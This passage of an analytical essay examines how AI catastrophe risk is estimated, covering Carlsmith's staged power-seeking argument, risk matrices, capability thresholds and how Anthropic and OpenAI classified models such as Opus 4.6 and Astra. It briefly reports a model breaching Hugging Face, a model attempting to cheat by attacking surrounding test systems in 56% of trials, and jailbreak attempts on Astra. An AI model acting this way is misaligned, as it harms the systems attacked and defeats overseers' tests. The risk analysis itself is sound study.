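| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
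| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith himself noted three possible biases: he might be treating the premises as less connected than they are, extra premises tend to lower the answer, and a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He thought the last of these might add a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

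Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that this style of reasoning gives answers that are much too low. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will get a final probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he had partly fallen for the fallacy too.

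Soares also showed that the estimate depends heavily on which outcome has to pass every stage. He supposed that humanity would survive only if it had at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem was fairly easy, and researchers addressed it seriously and competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three. That is fair, but Yudkowsky makes the same objection to staged arguments for low risk, which is that the list may leave out other routes.

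Carlsmith's main defence is that some claims do require several separate things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A good breakdown should have about as many steps as there are separate uncertainties, and if one cause links several steps, that cause should be a premise itself. He conceded that the fourth and fifth premises may be more closely linked than he had assumed, since a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be close to losing control.

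That concession could matter quite a bit, since raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would double the result to 10%. Carlsmith's estimate would still be far below 77%. In the three-premise version, Soares gives 95% to two premises that Carlsmith puts at 35% and 20%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe and how well society would respond to early failures. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain part of why Carlsmith's number was low, but it doesn't show which of them is right about those questions.

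Small errors in the same direction also compound. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points increases the result to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

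In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't say in his note which premises had changed, so we can't tell from the revision alone whether the original method was biased. In a later essay, he points out that someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance should think they are less than 50% likely to ever raise that estimate to 2%. By the same rule, he should have thought he was at most 50% likely to ever go from 5% to 10%. The doubling is therefore mildly surprising, but it isn't evidence of a serious mistake.

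Some of the increase could have been predictable. If the first two premises became certain and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. He gave that a 52% chance, and in the other 48% of cases the estimate would fall to zero. The average is still 5.1%, but the estimate is more likely to rise than fall. People watching AI improve may therefore become more worried without learning anything new about whether it is dangerous.

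A more recent exchange shows that the method can also exaggerate risk. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity might avoid extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI, with probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives a 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6% chance of disaster. The blogger knew of the fallacy and said he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying this doesn't guarantee that the estimates were made properly. He imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of a century. Each estimate sounds optimistic, but together they imply a 63% chance of extinction.

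Harms's example suggests that adding stages lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome has to pass all of them, whether survival or catastrophe. One check is to estimate both outcomes as sequences of stages and see whether their probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one estimate leaves out a route or a connection between steps.

Another approach is to carry the uncertainty about each step through to the end. Bates did this in *Dissolving AI Risk* and got a best estimate of 1.6%, with more than half the probability on worlds where the risk is below 3%. Bates thinks averages are misleading when the steps are this uncertain. They are misleading for someone who wants to know how well experts understand the risk, but a decision still depends on the average. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, someone who has to decide today should act as if it were 10%. They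 can use the spread to estimate how much they could gain by finding out more first. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers supplement experts' probability guesses with other tools for handling uncertainty.

### Labels that look like numbers

People are tempted to do arithmetic with stage numbers. In Oracle's suggested sales stages, for example, a deal's position in the list directly determines its percentage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm at level 1, 1 in 10,000 at level 2 and 1 in 100 at level 3. A company with two models at level 2 and a company with one at level 1 and one at level 3 both have an average level of 2, but the second company's total risk is about fifty times as high.

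Risk matrices have the same weakness. These are tables in which people rate a hazard's frequency and severity, often as low, medium or high, and read off a priority. Many organisations use them for terrorism, construction and climate risks. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix based on an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

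Cox also found that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random if more frequent risks tend to be less severe. In a simple matrix, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and values below 0.5 count as low. A risk is low priority if both values are low, high priority if both are high, and medium priority otherwise. The size of a risk is its frequency times its severity.

| | Frequency | Severity | Size of risk | Priority |
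|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor leaks | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| Equipment fires | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| Explosions | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.035 | Medium |

The fires are four times as large a risk as either of the others, but the matrix gives them the lowest priority. A manager who followed it would deal with them last, which is worse than choosing the order at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common, because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. The pattern probably applies to AI misuse too, because petty fraud is much more common than attempts at mass murder.

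The labels are more reliable at the extremes, because every high-priority risk in this matrix has a size of at least 0.25 and every low-priority risk is smaller than that. The middle category is less reliable because it covers sizes from almost 0 to almost 0.5. Cox concludes that people should use risk matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. Those judgements can differ so much that two users give opposite ratings to the same risk.

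### When a cut-off is enough

Discrete levels have a good defence, which starts from the decision that someone has to make. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on safeguards that would prevent a harm costing $1 billion. If the harm has probability p, the safeguards save p × $1 billion on average, so they are worth buying if

p > cost of safeguards / harm prevented = $10 million / $1 billion = 1%

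The company should buy them whether p is 2% or 40%, because the decision depends only on whether p is above 1%. A label that reliably shows this is all the company needs here.

If the threshold is in the right place, mistakes near it cost little. A company that buys the safeguards when p is 0.9% wastes $1 million on average. Failing to buy them when p is 5% costs it $40 million on average, but a reasonable test is much less likely to make an error that large. The noisy test described earlier therefore does less damage than its error rate suggests, because most of its errors occur where the two choices cost about the same.

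Medical statisticians mostly accept this defence. REMARK says that decisions require categories but statistical analysis doesn't. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* advises against splitting measurements into categories but mentions established cut-offs, such as the test scores that the US armed forces use to decide whom to enlist. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* says the advantages of categories include ease of communication and the ability to reflect stages of disease and the treatments that follow from them.

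Cut-offs may also be more trustworthy when there is little data. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that with few recorded outcomes, a continuous model can be unstable and need assumptions that the data can't support. Simple cut-offs chosen in advance lose some detail but are easier to reproduce and use. The argument is even stronger for AI catastrophes, because there is no large set of past cases to fit a smooth curve to.

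Fixing a level in advance also makes it harder to argue away. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer an estimate of 0.9% to one of 1.1%, and outsiders would struggle to show that the lower number was wrong. If the company had promised to add safeguards once a model solved ten of twenty specified tasks, and the model solved twelve, the company would have much less room to dispute the result. Before building his model of cryonics, Kaufman similarly decided how likely revival would have to be for him to sign up, so that he couldn't adjust the standard to suit the answer.

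This defence works only if the cut-off is near the point where the best action changes. If a company sets its threshold where p is really 5%, it will release a model with a 4% risk without safeguards, even though they would have saved it $30 million on average. AI developers define their thresholds by capability and usually don't estimate p, so they can't tell whether they have made this mistake. The right cut-off also depends on the circumstances. In a small private trial that could do only a tenth of the harm, the same safeguards would be worth buying only if p were above 10%.

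A single cut-off also isn't enough for choosing among three actions. Suppose the safeguards prevent only half the harm, while cancelling the release prevents all of it but costs $300 million. The company should then add safeguards if p is between 2% and 58%, and cancel if p is higher. A label that means "above 2%" doesn't help it decide whether to cancel. OpenAI partly deals with this by attaching different responses to its High and Critical levels.

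Labels also make it hard to add up risks. If a company releases ten models and the risk from each is independent and below 1%, the chance of at least one disaster could be anywhere from near zero to about 9.6%. Each release might look acceptable by itself even if the total risk is more than a government would tolerate.

A promise made in advance is useful only if it is hard to change later. Anthropic has reworded one of its thresholds, and Google allows itself to move its alert thresholds, perhaps for good reasons. But a company that can change a threshold after seeing a model's score loses much of the advantage of a fixed level over a probability estimate.

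Developers could keep the benefits of levels and lose less information by publishing the score and its likely error next to the level. If a model scored 49 on the noisy test described earlier, where the threshold is 50 and the typical error is 5 points, the company could truthfully report that the model had scored below the threshold. Anyone who saw the numbers would know that the model's true score was not much more likely to be below 50 than above it.

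## What happened when AI models came near a threshold?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times had to classify a model close to a threshold, usually with tests that couldn't settle whether it had crossed. The confidence they required before ruling a threshold out has varied a lot between models.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, which it designed to defend against sophisticated attackers other than governments. It had released every earlier model under a weaker standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, but the company began preparing them because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

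Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Under such a rule, a company must add protections once it can no longer make a good case that a model is safe, even if it doesn't know that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it gave its first High rating in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web. In the system card, the safety document that comes with a new model, OpenAI described the rating as a precaution and said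 there was no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards, nobody can now score these two decisions as forecasts.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and tests that stopped helping

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to a threshold for automated research. The threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Anthropic considered this a very high bar. A model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks and still not meet it, because the job also involves working with other people for weeks on loosely defined problems.

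Anthropic had built a set of difficult research tasks to test for this ability, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the results were no longer useful, and that it would probably stop using them.

Passing a saturated test is weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed one, and gives it an easy test. Of models over the threshold, 99% would pass, but so would 90% of similar models under it. A pass would therefore raise the evaluator's estimate only from 20% to about 22%.

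- If the model fails, the chance that it has crossed falls to (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 2%.
- If it passes, the chance is (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model is under the threshold, but passing is only weak evidence that it has crossed. Anthropic was therefore right that the passes did not prove a crossing, but it could no longer point to failed tests, which had been its best evidence against one.

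The results also depended on the software around the model. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools. That was more than double its result with the standard tools, which must therefore have been under 214 times, well below the 300-fold line.

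The tests also didn't follow a consistent order of difficulty. Anthropic used a set of 45 ordinary programming problems to check for a lower level of ability. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, below the pass mark of 22.5, but it passed most of the tests meant for the higher level. Anthropic treated the lower level as reached anyway.

### Sixteen employees

Anthropic could learn little more from the tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

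Anthropic contacted the last five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

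The staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so even people doing similar work disagreed widely about what the model could do. Anthropic had deliberately included employees who weren't heavy users, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people who rarely use a model know less about its limits.

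Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as a crossing, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but described the case for this conclusion as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and the situation as a "gray zone". It said that models in the near future would very likely be able to cross the threshold.

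A wrong answer would have mattered less than this suggests, because Anthropic took the main steps that a crossing would have required. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

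Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### An outside review

Later in February, Anthropic published its first general Risk Report, which again used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

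Their strongest objection was that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have picked the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The missing detail could change a decision. In an earlier example, a company should buy safeguards if the chance of a preventable harm is above 1%. If one in ten threshold crossings would lead to that harm, the company should buy them once the chance of a crossing is above 10%. The company can't tell from a staff member's answer of "under 50%" whether their estimate is above 10%.

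METR also questioned how Anthropic had handled the five who first answered differently. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but they gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. Anthropic had also contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, though some of the eleven who said "unlikely" could also have misread the threshold.

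One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR said the accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. In its original review, METR counted this as a significant fault in how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

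The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the wording and the small sample were minor problems.

Even fifteen clear answers leave considerable doubt about what the staff as a whole think. If 18% of all staff would have said yes, fifteen people chosen at random would still all say no about one time in twenty. The staff could also all agree and be wrong. After running randomised trials on developers' productivity, METR was sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It was even more sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools.

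This second doubt somewhat weakens METR's remedy. Adding an option for less than 1% would help only if employees can tell a 1% chance from a 10% one, though their answers would at least show whether they think they can.

METR had two further objections to the argument itself. First, ruling out full automation doesn't rule out AI greatly speeding up research, for example if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument.

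METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. In a separate review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) called the risk "very low but not negligible" and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

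That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it arrived after the release, too late for Anthropic's decision in early February. Similar evidence about the next model can't be available when someone has to decide whether to release it. Public use is also a limited test of this danger, because the automation that worried Anthropic would happen largely inside AI companies.

The review wasn't fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR said that the company removed nothing and that it wants to end such vetoes. The reviewers still published criticisms that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. Their agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

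### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). Astra had first become known a few days earlier for solving ten long-standing mathematical problems at a cost of about $2,000 each. OpenAI reached its conclusion about cybersecurity the night before the announcement, after several days of tests and assessments by experts. It had rated all its earlier models High at most.

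OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting for a firmer answer. It also began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools, including in training. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

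Astra was only part of the reason for these measures, since OpenAI would probably have tightened its security after another model breached Hugging Face, whatever Astra's level. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring that other model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The precautions taken over Astra might have turned out to be unnecessary, but underestimating the other model had allowed a real attack.

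The new monitoring system applies "cannot rule out" logic to individual alarms. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it had not done for any earlier model. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of offensive skill, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent software flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than the previous model and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended web browser and a well-defended operating system, and it succeeded against both.

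This is much stronger evidence than the survey of Anthropic's staff, because in tests the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. Applying the definition still took some judgement. One way to meet it is to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's announcement described success against a few. It seems reasonable to conclude that Astra could do the same to many others, but test scores can't determine how many is enough.

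In the announcement, OpenAI also cleared Astra for release, judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI had further layers of protection to catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

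OpenAI also gave models impossible or very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is large, but the absence of attempts in testing doesn't show that Astra's rate is zero. A model that cheated 3% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 tests without cheating.

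OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for safeguards during the development of a Critical model. It also called for OpenAI to halt further work on the model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's halt was partial. It stopped some work for two weeks but continued smaller training runs under tighter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place and four days before the designation.

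By the time OpenAI called Astra Critical, therefore, it already had a standard for Critical models and believed it had met that standard. Whether it should have halted everything between 7 August and 28 August depends on what it was obliged to do while it was possible, but unconfirmed, that Astra had crossed the threshold. A strict reader would say that if a company can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it should act as if the model has. OpenAI did this for security, but not for development as a whole.

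The episode is still some of the best evidence that thresholds affect what companies do. OpenAI delayed an important model, at what it called great cost, while it was unsure of the model's capability level. The Hugging Face breach makes it hard to say, though, how much of the delay was due to the threshold.

### Biology, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

The biology tests have been harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4.6 had reached its higher biological threshold, but said the judgement was "less clear" than it would like. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass all six tests in a computational biology set. It also scored 60% on a set of unusual biology questions, compared with 14% for biologists with PhDs who tried some of them. Anthropic didn't know what score on those questions would be worrying, so it gave them little weight.

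The main evidence on the other side was a trial in which scientists planned a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help. Graders counted critical errors, up to 18. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The group that used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the result was reassuring by either standard.

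Comparing models on this trial is harder because Anthropic gave the groups different amounts of time: two days with Opus 4, three with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4 group averaged 8.4 errors and the Opus 4.5 group 5.6, with the Opus 4.6 group in between. Groups with more time made fewer errors, so the differences may have little to do with the models.

By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known types of weapon, according to the model's system card. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That doubt seems fair, because tests that models fail by a wide margin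 can show that today's model is under the threshold, but not how far the next one will advance.

### Moving the thresholds

In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold it had used for Opus 4.6 "to better track the threat model of concern", and Mythos 5.2 stayed under the revised version. The new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that as a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other ways a model could help someone make a new weapon.

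Anthropic changed its research threshold more drastically. Two weeks after it published its finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold about entry-level researchers, it dropped that threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the old and new policies. The old policy had two research thresholds that the company had not yet reached. The new policy kept only the higher one, which concerns doubling the pace of AI progress. For a model over the lower threshold, Anthropic had promised a full argument that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. It no longer promises one, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

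Anthropic removed a threshold in the same month that it said models in the near future would probably be able to cross it. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the company removed the threshold to avoid the consequences of crossing it. A company learns most about a definition's faults when it applies the definition to a borderline case, so even an honest company would be most likely to change it then.

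The direction of the changes is more informative than their timing. Dropping the lower research threshold, narrowing the one for novel weapons and lowering the error mark in the laboratory trial all made it harder for a model to count as having crossed a threshold. If Anthropic were only correcting mistakes, some corrections should make crossing easier. An innocent explanation is that developers often set early thresholds low on purpose, for timely warning, and later find them too low. Three changes from one company aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

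A company could remove much of the suspicion by applying both the old and new definitions to its next few models and publishing both results. Anthropic did something close to this in the laboratory trial. It reported both marks and the score, so readers could see that the change made no difference to Opus 4.6.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to keep adjusting their rules. He thinks a company will change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed even when it hasn't. He has been fairly satisfied with Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release. But he argues that a company should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a particular model is waiting to be released, and should sometimes accept real drawbacks from a rule it has come to think is wrong.

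### A reason not to declare a crossing

Anthropic gave another reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic acknowledged this gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could mislead the public about the risk.

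The size of this incentive depends on how much of the harm the company would pay for. Suppose declaring a crossing would cost a company $300 million in delays and would prevent a possible harm of $1 billion. For society, the declaration is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 30%. But if the company would bear only $200 million of the harm, it loses money by declaring even when the harm is certain. Its staff may still declare a crossing when they should, but they would be acting against the company's financial interest, and on evidence vague enough to support either answer.

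Anthropic's main justification was still the danger of pausing on its own, which it said would also take away its ability to do safety research. Its new approach partly separates the assessment from the penalty. The company describes the level of risk, whatever it is, in a Risk Report and then explains why it is going ahead.

Williams and Freund, writing in their own names, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind or used an existing exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its own models added little risk. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more. They also valued that the reports cover some models only Anthropic's staff can use.

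Their concerns are serious, though. They think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also expect that a report of high risk would attract much less attention than a pause. Other companies could copy the weaker promises but not the reports. And Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, except in narrow circumstances, chooses whether outsiders review its reports.

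*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, was harsher. He argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder to trust the company and harder for companies and governments to coordinate. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change openly and in advance, which he considered more honest than quietly altering the policy just before a release. But he thought that having a good reason to break a promise doesn't free a company from the consequences.

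Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Removing the penalty should make Anthropic's assessments more candid but also reduce their effect. If the company reports a high risk and releases the model anyway, the public will know more about the risk but won't be any safer unless someone else acts on the report.

### What "cannot rule out" says about probability

A company rules out a threshold when it thinks the chance that a model has crossed is below some limit. If the limit is t, then "cannot rule out" means

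P(crossed) ≥ t

and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what t is. If it is 1%, the phrase covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty. If it is 50%, it means that the model has probably crossed.

The limit also seems to vary. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, which suggests a low limit. For Opus 4.6, it accepted answers of "under 50%" as part of the case for ruling out that the model had crossed its threshold. A model with a 30% chance of having crossed might therefore have received extra safeguards under the first approach but not under the second. The two judgements concerned different dangers, so different limits could be justified, but only if someone had chosen them deliberately.

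The phrase "can't rule out" can also reflect the tests more than the model. When a company's tests become saturated, there are more models for which it can't rule out a threshold, even if none of them is dangerous. Better tests would lower that number even if the models stayed the same. Someone who hears the phrase needs to know whether the model did alarmingly well or the company ran out of useful tests. With Astra, the main reason was that the model did alarmingly well.

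With enough cases, people could estimate the probability that "cannot rule out" turns into a confirmed crossing by counting how often it has, as drug companies do with trial phases. So far, Astra is confirmed, and Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent remain unresolved. The rate is 100% if only resolved cases count and one in three if the unresolved ones are treated as false alarms, and neither figure is much use for predicting the next case.

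Even confirming that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't establish how likely harm is. OpenAI became confident that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and in the same announcement judged the risk low enough for release. It did not estimate how likely severe harm was, with or without the safeguards.

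## Can evaluation results be converted into probabilities of harm?

OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could break into well-defended systems. The probability of harm also depends on who would use the model to do this, how often they would try and how much damage they would do. Testing the model alone can't measure these factors. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to estimate them, mostly for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

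### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and set its capability thresholds there. The company would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about particular models, because it can test for abilities more reliably than it can estimate risk.

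Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Its analysts think a model that can do only an easy task would add 0.01 points, one that can do a medium task 0.05, and one that can do a hard task 0.4. The company would set its threshold between the medium and hard tasks. But if the estimates might be ten times too low, a model that can do the medium task could add 0.5 points, and one that can do only the easy task could add 0.1, which is the company's entire limit.

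A limit on risk also lets a company compare different dangers. If it writes its thresholds for cyber attacks and weapons separately, they may unintentionally correspond to very different chances of disaster. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

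They still advise against basing a decision on a risk estimate alone. When they wrote, there were few past incidents to count, so estimates had to come from models and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments know more about hostile groups and weak points in national defences. A company making the estimate may also want it to be low.

For now, they therefore suggest that an estimate above the limit should trigger a milder response than an automatic stop, such as more testing or a warning to the board or a regulator. A company could even keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it allows some of the excuses that a limit was meant to prevent.

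Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, to make it harder for any one person to bias the total. Each assessor would need to know which earlier steps to assume have succeeded. Otherwise, the company could not validly multiply their estimates.

Choosing the risk limit is hard even in industries with good data. UK nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues report limits from various industries and countries for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and these range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Better estimates of AI risk would not settle which of these limits a society should adopt.

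### A cyber attack in six steps

SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks, has published a method for calculating such risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They developed the method on cyber attacks, which are common and cause damage measurable in dollars. The numbers below are invented and describe a scenario in which criminal groups break into medium-sized companies and demand a ransom.

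| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $194 million | 3.9 |

Although each factor less than doubles, the total nearly quadruples. A test that measured only how much the model improved an attacker's chance of success would show a ratio of 1.8 and miss more than half of the overall effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper with the full cyber models, therefore reports separately how AI changes the success rate, the number of attacks, and the size and value of the victims attackers can target.

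The first step is to choose the scenarios. Murray and colleagues sort attacks by attacker, target and type, and their lists give 560 combinations. They remove the implausible ones and favour those with a historical record. Favouring these makes numbers easier to find, but it could leave out an attack that only AI makes possible. They think this risk is tolerable in a forecast for the next twelve months.

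The second step is to split each scenario into its factors, and the chance of success into smaller parts. In the invented scenario, the attackers have to get in, reach valuable data and get the victim to pay. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, an attempt succeeds 5% of the time. Smaller parts are easier for an expert to judge, but each split adds a risk of leaving out a route the attackers could take, and different experts may picture different attacks.

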